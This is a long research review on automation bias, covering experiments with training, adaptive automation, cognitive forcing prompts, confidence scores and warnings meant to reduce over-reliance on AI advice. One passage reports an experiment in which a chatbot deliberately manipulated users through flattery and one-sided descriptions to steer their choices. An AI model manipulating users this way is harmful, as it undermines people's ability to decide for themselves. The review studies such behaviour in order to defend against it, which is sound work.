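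The trained crews still followed more than two wrong instructions in five, so the training reduced the bias without preventing it. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues reported a later experiment on prescribing software in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), and likewise judged that efforts to get people to verify advice had met with limited success.

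### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Operators may find a warning about failures less convincing than experiencing a failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people running a process-control simulation. An automated aid diagnosed faults in the simulated plant and recommended how to handle them. Only some participants encountered rare failures of the aid during training.

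Bahner and colleagues recorded how much of the relevant system information each participant looked at before accepting the aid's diagnosis, so they could observe poor checking even when the diagnosis was right. Participants often checked too little. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more, though still not always enough. When the aid later gave a false recommendation, those who followed it tended to have checked least.

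The experiment therefore gives good evidence that exposure to failures increases checking, but with only 24 participants, it gives much weaker evidence of how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent. The effect may also fade after weeks of correct advice, since the latest outcomes heavily influenced people in the experiments that Strickland and colleagues re-examined. Refresher sessions might restore it, but an experiment lasting a few hours cannot show how often operators would need them.

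### A confidence display for pilots in icing conditions

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots case-by-case information about a decision aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for largely opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse.

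Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like a real aircraft. All of them knew the overall reliability of a decision aid, and half also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

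This experiment provides stronger evidence for practice than most of the student experiments, because the participants were experienced pilots and the researchers measured whether the aircraft stalled. An approach in icing conditions is demanding, so the result suggests busy people can use such a cue. The experiment does not establish how much more they would gain in calm conditions. The display depended on the system's confidence being informative, and a system that is confidently wrong could mislead a pilot further.

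### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Another approach interrupts the automation instead of adding information. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had participants track a target and manage fuel over three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. Midway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over. In a comparison group, the task stayed automated throughout.

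All the groups caught few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over caught significantly more failures once the automation was running again. The benefit carried over into later work under the same multitask conditions, which most of the other measures have not achieved.

The fixed timetable would be easier for an employer to use because it needs no information about the operator. Selecting only poor monitors requires knowing who has missed a failure. Researchers know this in a simulator because they planted the failure, but in a working plant a missed failure may remain unknown until it causes damage. Taking over a task also gives the operator ten minutes of extra work, so a supervisor would have to choose a time when the operator could spare the attention.

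### Automation that responds to workload

Adaptive automation changes how much a machine does according to the situation or the operator's state. For example, a system might take over a task when the operator is overloaded and return it when the load falls. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report for the US Navy from the early 1990s, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues described adaptive automation as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting drawbacks such as pilot complacency.

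Some early systems measured brain activity. Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of a Psychophysiological System for Adaptive Automation*, switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control according to an index of each person's engagement. In one comparison group, the switches followed another participant's index, and in another they were random. People whose own brain activity controlled the switches tracked better and reported less workload, so the timing of the help mattered as well as the amount.

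In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) had participants supervise simulated air and ground vehicles while watching for changes on a map. Automated target recognition switched on when a participant noticed too few of the changes. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload under this system than when target recognition was always on.

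Both experiments therefore showed improvements in performance as well as comfort. But tracking a target and noticing changes on a map are different from catching the automation's mistakes. When automation takes over one task, an operator may do the others better and still accept whatever the automation does on that task.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. "Return to manual" means stepping in when automation fails to complete an action. There were 30 conflicts, in which two aircraft would have come too close, and the automation missed six. Half the students used automation that resolved conflicts by itself. The other half used automation that only highlighted converging aircraft at the same altitude and left the students to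 decide which pairs were in conflict.

Students with the more powerful automation took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they resolved about as many. Griffiths and colleagues relate this to a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which more automation lowered workload and improved routine performance but made recovery from failures worse. A system that takes over more work whenever the operator is overloaded could therefore make the operator slower to catch its failures at the busiest times. Handing work back instead keeps the operator more involved but adds to their workload.

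### When operators' states predict missed failures

An adaptive system also needs a signal that an operator is likely to miss a failure. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether people's own ratings could provide one, though they did not build such a system. They paused the simulation every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10.

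The odds of a student resolving a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that workload rose above the student's own average. A student who usually resolved three out of four would resolve about 63 per cent when workload was one point higher. The odds fell by a factor of 1.4 for each extra point of fatigue. Students performed better as their trust rose, perhaps because they trusted the automation more once they had learned to predict what it would miss. The researchers did not manipulate workload, fatigue or trust, so something else, such as a crowded period, could have affected both the ratings and the results.

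The findings also differ from those of the group's earlier experiment, in which 102 students used the same self-resolving automation. There, students stepped in more slowly as their trust rose, the less tired students stepped in faster as their fatigue rose, and workload had no effect. In the 2025 experiment, students using that automation did not show the trust or fatigue effects, and higher workload predicted more missed conflicts. An engineer designing a trigger from the first experiment would have monitored trust and ignored workload, the better predictor in the second.

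Griffiths and colleagues note that students in the later experiment reported more workload and fatigue, which may have made an effect of workload easier to detect. But the samples were similar, and students in the two experiments resolved missed conflicts about equally well. If the useful signals change between two experiments this similar, engineers can't assume that a trigger that works in one control room will work in another. Frequent ratings may also be impractical at work, and Griffiths and colleagues mention doubts that wearable sensors measure mental states reliably.

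### Frequent failures and low stakes

In a simulator, researchers can randomly assign people to designs and give everyone the same failure at the same point, so they can attribute a difference in how many failures people catch to the design. They can also study failures that an airline might see only once in several years.

Experiments that fit into an afternoon have to make failures much more common than they are in real work. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100, and the automation in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment missed one conflict in five. An operator whose equipment has worked for years gets far fewer reminders to check it, so these experiments may understate how inattentive people become. However, their participants had much less at stake than a pilot, who may die after missing a failure. Griffiths and colleagues offered a performance bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars.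 Such low stakes could lead the experiments to overstate the problem.

Nobody knows whether these opposing distortions cancel out, so over-reliance rates measured in a simulator are a poor guide to the rates in a cockpit. Comparisons between designs should carry over better, but a prompt or display that helps for an hour may stop helping once operators have seen it thousands of times.

### The Goddard review

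Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched for evidence across aviation, healthcare and other fields, and included 74 of the 13,821 papers they found. They list five main measures that might reduce automation bias: training, emphasis on the user's accountability, the position of advice on the screen, updated confidence levels, and information instead of a recommendation.

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, gives a fuller account. Several entries rest on one experiment each. The evidence for updated confidence is McGuirl and Sarter's icing study. The evidence on screen position conflicts. One study found that people followed wrong advice more often when it was prominent, while another found that moving a monitoring task to the centre of the screen did not affect complacency. The preference for information over commands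 comes from a 2001 study by Sarter, who suggested that a display of the aircraft's status causes less over-reliance than a command. A command lets the user skip a step of the decision, which is especially tempting under time pressure.

Goddard's thesis also cites mixed evidence on the effects of strain. In some studies, heavier workloads went with more reliance or poorer monitoring, but in one, harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely.

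The review's best-known finding is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. That figure comes from only four of the studies, all in healthcare.

| Task | Errors with wrong computer output | Errors in the comparison group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading heart tracings with case histories | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Reading heart tracings, hospital residents | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
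| Reading heart tracings, 30 physicians | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Checking drug-infusion orders, nurses | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| Combined | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined ratio is 1.11 to 1.44. The harm is probably real, but wrong output raised the error rate by only about 12 percentage points, because people in the comparison groups made many of the same errors.

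The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every answer as independent even though the 30 physicians supplied 360 of them. The nurses' study also fits poorly. It compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, so the computer did not advise the nurses as it did the physicians. None of the four studies tested strain, and the combined figure measures the harm from wrong output, not the benefit of any remedy.

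Goddard regards changes from a right answer to a wrong one as the clearest measure of automation bias. In four other studies, which recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system, clinicians made such changes in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In the study with the lowest rate, they changed wrong answers to right ones twice as often.

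## Experiments that make users think before they accept advice

Clinicians who change a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a computer evidently knew enough to get the case right. Buçinca and colleagues review research on diagnostic error which also found that many wrong diagnoses come from biased thinking and from putting the facts together badly, even though the doctor has the necessary knowledge. In 2003, the physician Pat Croskerry proposed cognitive forcing strategies, such as always considering another diagnosis, to counter such errors.

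The medical evidence for such strategies is mixed. A 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues found that they did not reduce bias in diagnostic reasoning. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), on ophthalmologists' views of ways to reduce bias when they use clinical AI, cites this trial. Doctors must remember to use a strategy they have learned, but software can require users to complete the step before they continue.

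### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions for AI advice with 199 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so guessing would get the ingredient right 10 per cent of the time and both choices right 1 per cent of the time.

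A simulated AI gave good advice on 75 per cent of the meals. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the second-largest source, which contained little. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who compared the list with the photograph could notice that, say, the rice was missing from the list.

Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs withheld the same material at first, each for its own reason:

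- **Answer first:** the researchers expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with their own choices, which they could then revise.
- **Advice on request:** the researchers used a button because earlier research had found that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea.
- **Enforced wait:** the researchers expected people to form a hypothesis while a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and then to check the explanation against it.

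Each participant used two randomly chosen designs, with a set of 13 meals for each. The first meal in each set was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with wrong advice. Some participants worked without AI for one of their two sets.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
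| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Fully correct answer when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Fully correct answer, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing designs lowered the over-reliance rate for the first choice by 16 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, participants with plain explanations chose the right ingredient 41 points less often than people working alone on the same meals, and those with forcing designs 22 points less often. For the complete answer, the share who followed the wrong advice fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not a significant change.

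Overall accuracy did not improve significantly on either measure, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Whichever design they used, people with AI did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone.

### Better judgment or less agreement

The averages also give a rough estimate of how often people chose the right ingredient when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong. People with plain explanations chose the right ingredient on 56 per cent of all meals but only 8 per cent of those with wrong advice, so they must have chosen it on about 72 per cent of meals with right advice. The same calculation gives about 67 per cent for the forcing designs.

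Over-reliance fell by 16 points, while under-reliance rose by about 5. If forcing had only made people more sceptical, the two changes should have been closer in size, so participants probably got better at telling right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Over 100 meals, forcing would add about five right choices on the 25 with wrong advice and lose about four on the 75 with right advice.

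On these figures, forcing would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong on fewer than about one meal in five. That threshold is uncertain because the averages have standard errors of 2 or 3 points, about half the estimated rise in under-reliance. Still, it suggests using a forcing step on every case when the system is often wrong, and only on some cases when the system is more reliable.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a delay that applied only when a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10. The system displayed its recommendation, then made the participant wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced inappropriate reliance and, unlike forcing in the meal experiment, made final decisions more accurate. A message that the AI was thinking had neither effect, even when trust was low.

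### Whether more demanding steps work better

There is little sign so far that forcing steps work better when they require more thought, as they should if forcing works by making people think. In the meal experiment, answering first required the most thought, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the button or the wait. The comparison was weak because each design had only about 44 users on average, who each saw three pieces of wrong advice. But Jessica's suggestion to use a plain interruption as the baseline is relevant, since the wait was close to one and neither of the other designs clearly beat it.

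Partial explanations leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues compared them with full explanations and with no explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected the spelling and grammar of short texts.

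Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Leaving a gap for users to fill therefore gave them no advantage, and the benefit of partial explanations may have come entirely from the part they showed. This is consistent with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a highlighted path helped because it made checking easy. De Jong and colleagues see a use for partial explanations in fields such as medical diagnosis, but their results give more support to full explanations, at least where users can check them quickly.

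Requiring users to write a reply has not shown a clear benefit either. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques, such as flattering them or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. When monitoring software detected such a technique, it displayed a warning and a question to reflect on. One group could dismiss the warning, while another had to type a reply before continuing.

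Participants without any help chose the option the chatbot favoured 71.7 per cent of the time. The dismissable warning lowered this to 53.7 per cent. With a compulsory reply added, it was 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from either other figure. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment can't establish that the reply made the warning less effective, but it provides no reason to add one. The software accepted any text, so participants could comply without thinking.

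The favoured option also wasn't always objectively wrong, so these figures measure resistance to steering more than strict over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* hypothesises that composing a reply may use up attention people need to examine the chatbot's message. This would matter a great deal under strain, but the experiment did not measure attention or load.

Forcing functions have also failed in some studies. *AI Watchdog* reports that Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tried them on biased AI advice about mental health emergencies and that they did not reduce the bias. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice, including questions that prompted users to reflect on the AI's reasoning, and found that users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles language models play in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation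 bias worse.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved appropriate reliance. But among the experiments they reviewed, which tested many kinds of measure, seven reported a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

### Prompts for reviewing an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan and then a draft based on it, so the user has to judge whether a whole approach makes sense rather than assess a single recommendation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing prompts on this kind of work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

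The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the output was, completed their group's prompt, rated the output again and wrote feedback.

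One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The researchers counted participants as over-relying if they accepted a faulty draft in their feedback.

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and no other two groups differed significantly. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively, but it did not do significantly better than having no prompt. Adding the what-if exercise to it brought no detectable benefit. The control group had more reason to think than most users would, since all participants rated the output twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback. This may have hidden a benefit of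 the prompts.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. In the adjusted analysis, people also did better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted result.

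A reversed code for accuracy would explain both discrepancies. If so, the assumptions prompt roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt; otherwise, it lowered them. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether the prompt is better than no prompt, though both analyses found a significant difference between the two kinds of prompt.

Participants rated their workload on a shortened version of the NASA questionnaire, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups (H = 2.99, p = 0.39, where H is the statistic from a test that compares ranked ratings). The ratings did differ greatly between tasks (H = 73.21, p < 0.001), mainly because the short warm-up task was easier, so the questionnaire could detect at least some differences in workload.

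However, every participant did all five tasks but used only one kind of prompt, so the experiment was better at detecting differences between tasks than between prompts. It could have missed a modest extra load from the prompts. When rating the prompts themselves, participants found the assumptions prompt less mentally demanding than the two exercises together. Participants also had time to spare, and a prompt that adds little to their workload might add more for someone already short of attention.

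### What users think of the extra step

Buçinca and colleagues predicted and found that the better a design prevents over-reliance, the less people like it. Based on average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, people only mildly disliked the designs that forced them to think first.

| Statement | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
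| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing designs differed significantly from plain explanations on only one of the four ratings, complexity. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any rating, so the experiment does not show that people particularly disliked one of them. Participants clearly preferred either kind of AI help to none.

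The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational. When the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, people performed better with systems they trusted and liked less. But catching the mistakes may have caused the lower ratings, since someone who sees an AI make mistakes has good reason to trust it less and want it less. An otherwise popular design that helped people catch the same mistakes might have lost their approval too.

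Some users welcome the extra step. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. Seven found the version without a prompt least useful. Only one preferred it overall, complaining that the what-if question interrupted their thinking. Users' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt will work. In the main experiment, people rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not reduce over-reliance any further.

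Tolerance for friction may also depend on the setting. In the Communications of the ACM news feature *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals making high-stakes decisions may accept friction, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. Hospital staff often can't abandon their software, but they can learn to complete a forcing step with as little thought as possible.

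Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. According to Communications of the ACM, the Harvard group has since built a system that uses probing questions to estimate how much a user will rely on the AI, then adjusts how much it intervenes. Such a system has to predict which decisions need help, and people may stop thinking about the cases where it doesn't intervene.

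### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mostly help people who already enjoy thinking hard. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split participants at the median. Overall, high scorers got 44 per cent of their answers fully correct, compared with 23 per cent for low scorers.

With forcing, high scorers followed 57 per cent of the wrong ingredient choices, down from 77 per cent without it. Low scorers followed 37 per cent, down from 50 per cent, but this drop was not statistically significant. On meals with wrong advice, fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent for high scorers. They rose from 3 to about 6 per cent for low scorers, which was also not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

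The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the evidence for unequal benefit comes mainly from the complete answers, which both groups rarely got right. Over-reliance on the first choice fell proportionally by about a quarter in both groups. Low scorers also became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, improving from 9 to 26 per cent, while high scorers improved from 8 to 29 per cent. Finding a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other does not establish that the two changes differ.

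With plain explanations, low scorers followed the AI's wrong choice less often than high scorers did, because they more often made a different mistake (38 per cent of the time against 16). Some may have been guessing or paying little attention. A forcing function can interrupt people before they accept the AI's answer, but they still need skill and interest to find a better one.

Other research links need for cognition to how people use AI. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in this trait benefited more from explanations and performed better. A study of 1,000 students in Beijing, described in Communications of the ACM, found that a general willingness to think mattered more for scepticism towards ChatGPT than a wish to know whether a particular answer was accurate. Cau and Spano, who studied AI-assisted loan approval, recommend adapting explanations to the user's personality and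 the task. Since Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear effect of the trait in their hardest mazes, an employer would have little basis for using a questionnaire to decide which design each employee gets.

Trust may be a better way to identify the people who need help. In the meal experiment, participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong ingredient choices. In *AI Watchdog*, people who trusted AI more also went along with the chatbot more often, though the correlation was small (0.22) and the researchers measured trust after the conversation. The pause in *Adjust for Trust* depended on the user's trust, so it could adapt as that trust changed, unlike a pause based on a fixed trait.

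In the meal experiment, people who scored high on appetite for thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations, whereas low scorers rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that low scorers might benefit from, and accept, stricter designs, though they did not test any.

### Repetition and realism

Participants in the meal experiment used each design for only 13 meals, and those who reviewed AI plans did five tasks in about an hour. Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments track how reliance develops over time. These results therefore can't show whether a forcing function still works after a month.

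There is reason to expect these designs to lose some of their effect with repeated use. Vance and colleagues (2018), cited in *AI Watchdog*, studied how people come to ignore computer security warnings that they see repeatedly. The meal experiment also made participants wait by claiming that the AI was processing the image, though the AI was only simulated. Regular users might work out that the delay was artificial and spend it on something else.

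A compulsory step may lose its effect more slowly than a warning, since users can't ignore it. In the experiment on AI plans, participants had to examine the assumptions behind only one step, but on average they examined several. That is a good sign for an hour-long session, when the task is new and a researcher is paying for careful work. It is much less certain that people would keep doing this after hundreds of plans.

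Most of the evidence comes from people with little knowledge of the task and little reason to care about the outcome. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. In the meal experiment, the best performer in each batch won a three-dollar bonus, and the researchers removed 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Such inattention is a poor model of a professional's over-reliance.

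Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to apply more widely, because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. Expertise could change the result in either direction, though. A pathologist may form a first estimate within seconds of seeing a slide, so answering first would take less effort than it did for people guessing at carbohydrates. But the pathologist may also be more confident in that estimate, and so reject correct AI advice more often.

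These experiments did not give people a second task or rush them, but other researchers have since tested an answer-first design under time pressure.

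## Experiments with confidence scores, warnings and explanations

A compulsory step takes the user time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Designers can instead use confidence scores or warnings to show users where a check is most likely to catch an error, or explanations to make checking quicker.

### What a calibrated score offers

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with a score of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other score. Suppose that software reads 100 slides. It gives 80 of them a score of 95 per cent and is right on 76, and it gives the other 20 a score of 60 per cent and is right on 12. These scores are perfectly calibrated. If a pathologist has time to check only 20 slides, a random 20 would contain 2.4 of the 12 errors on average, whereas the 20 low-scoring slides contain 8.

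Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Software that gave every slide a score of 88 per cent would also be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 88 slides overall, but the score would not help anyone choose which slides to check. Scores of 99 and 80 per cent for the same two groups would be overconfident, but a user could still tell from them which 20 slides to check. A user who took these numbers literally, however, would check too little.

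Also, marking a case as doubtful helps only if the user can then do better than the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

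### When the score points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered first, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26 per cent of the puzzles.

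The researchers called a confidence label calibrated when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels and five had a medium label. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy rose by 20 per cent after calibrated advice and by 2 per cent after miscalibrated advice. These figures are percentage points, since they are differences in the share of correct answers. A 20-point gain from a starting point of 26 per cent would bring accuracy to 46 per cent, a relative increase of more than three-quarters.

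The experiment also measured automation bias by comparing how often people gave up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept it. This measure was 0.14 when the wrong advice had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence label. Read as simple odds, these figures mean that people gave up a right answer about 12 and 32 per cent of the time. The label had a larger effect when the advice was right. By the same reading, people whose first answer was wrong rejected the AI's right one about 35 per cent of the time when the label showed high confidence and 86 per cent when it showed low confidence.

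Everyone in the experiment used the same AI. Its high and low confidence labels were right on eight puzzles and wrong on seven, which made them almost uninformative overall, but people believed them anyway. Because only a set of answers can be calibrated, the experiment did not compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. The 20-point gain instead measures how much a label helps when it happens to be right, and no real system could achieve that in every case. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it cannot establish how much the labels added to the advice itself.

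People can learn to discount a misleading confidence score if they find out quickly when it was wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a display of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, participants accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials but only 19 per cent in the last ten.

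When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, participants had more trouble, and 44 per cent did not learn to use the score. Everyone in the experiment found out immediately after each answer whether they were right and had nothing else to do, but a busy pathologist may have neither advantage.

Another approach adjusts the displayed confidence score to suit the way people read it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) altered calibrated scores using prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge probabilities in risky choices, and the altered scores improved people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence also improved people's accuracy, but they warn that such distortions could increase over-reliance when the stakes are high. Scores adjusted for the average user will also mislead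 anyone who already takes the numbers at face value.

### Doubt about a whole answer or its parts

A language model's answer may combine a well-known fact with a weak inference, and a single confidence score doesn't show which part is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty, using eight difficult medical questions with two possible answers each. The model answered four correctly. One group saw a single score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw no scores. All participants could open links or search the web.

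| | No scores | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Followed wrong advice | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The shaded words increased agreement with the model whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw the diagram checked less. They opened a link for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the control group, and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. They were also less confident in their own answers.

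Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. But if it had done this well, people should have followed less of the wrong advice. The scores may have been the problem, because the researchers deliberately used typical ones, which often stay high when the model is wrong. Each display also used a different method to calculate its scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from that of the method.

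The most direct way to signal uncertainty is to withhold advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised them or, as they knew, advised only selectively. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more advice from the selective AI, while those who did not tended to accept less. The AI withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. A real system would sometimes give wrong advice, and users who think it gives advice only when its confidence is high might accept those errors more readily.

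### General warnings

A general warning is easy to add because it doesn't require a score for each case, but it doesn't help the user decide which cases to check.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested ways of introducing lay users to a system's limitations. They had 418 people in the United Kingdom view 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, some participants received only basic information. Others also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A final group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output.

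Learning about this weakness had small and inconsistent effects. Compared with people given only basic information, those told about it gave different trust and accuracy ratings for individual cases, and some of these ratings differed in how well they matched the AI's performance. Overall trust did not differ once the researchers accounted for how much people trusted AI to begin with. The set of images a person saw explained about 30 per cent of the variation in how well their case ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained only about 3 per cent.

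Ratings did not become better matched to performance over the 15 cases. Participants were not told the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, unlike the people in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Ventura and colleagues did not ask participants to diagnose the lesions or give them any way to check a prediction, so the effects on checking and decision accuracy remain unknown.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Check the box!*. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had missed an academic title. Participants had up to ten minutes per job and could find these mistakes by opening the applicants' details.

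One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems sometimes make errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
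|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The error warning led people to check more on some measures, though only 4 of 18 comparisons with the basic group were significant. It did not lead to significantly better choices. The reminder of responsibility affected neither checking nor choices, although Skitka's students had made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable. Kupfer and colleagues point out that participants in an experiment already expect to be evaluated, which makes it hard to add to their sense of responsibility.

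People who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, so checking was worthwhile. But every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. The warned group also rated its own decisions significantly higher than the basic group rated theirs. A risk with general warnings is that people who have done some extra checking may feel they have caught the errors when they haven't.

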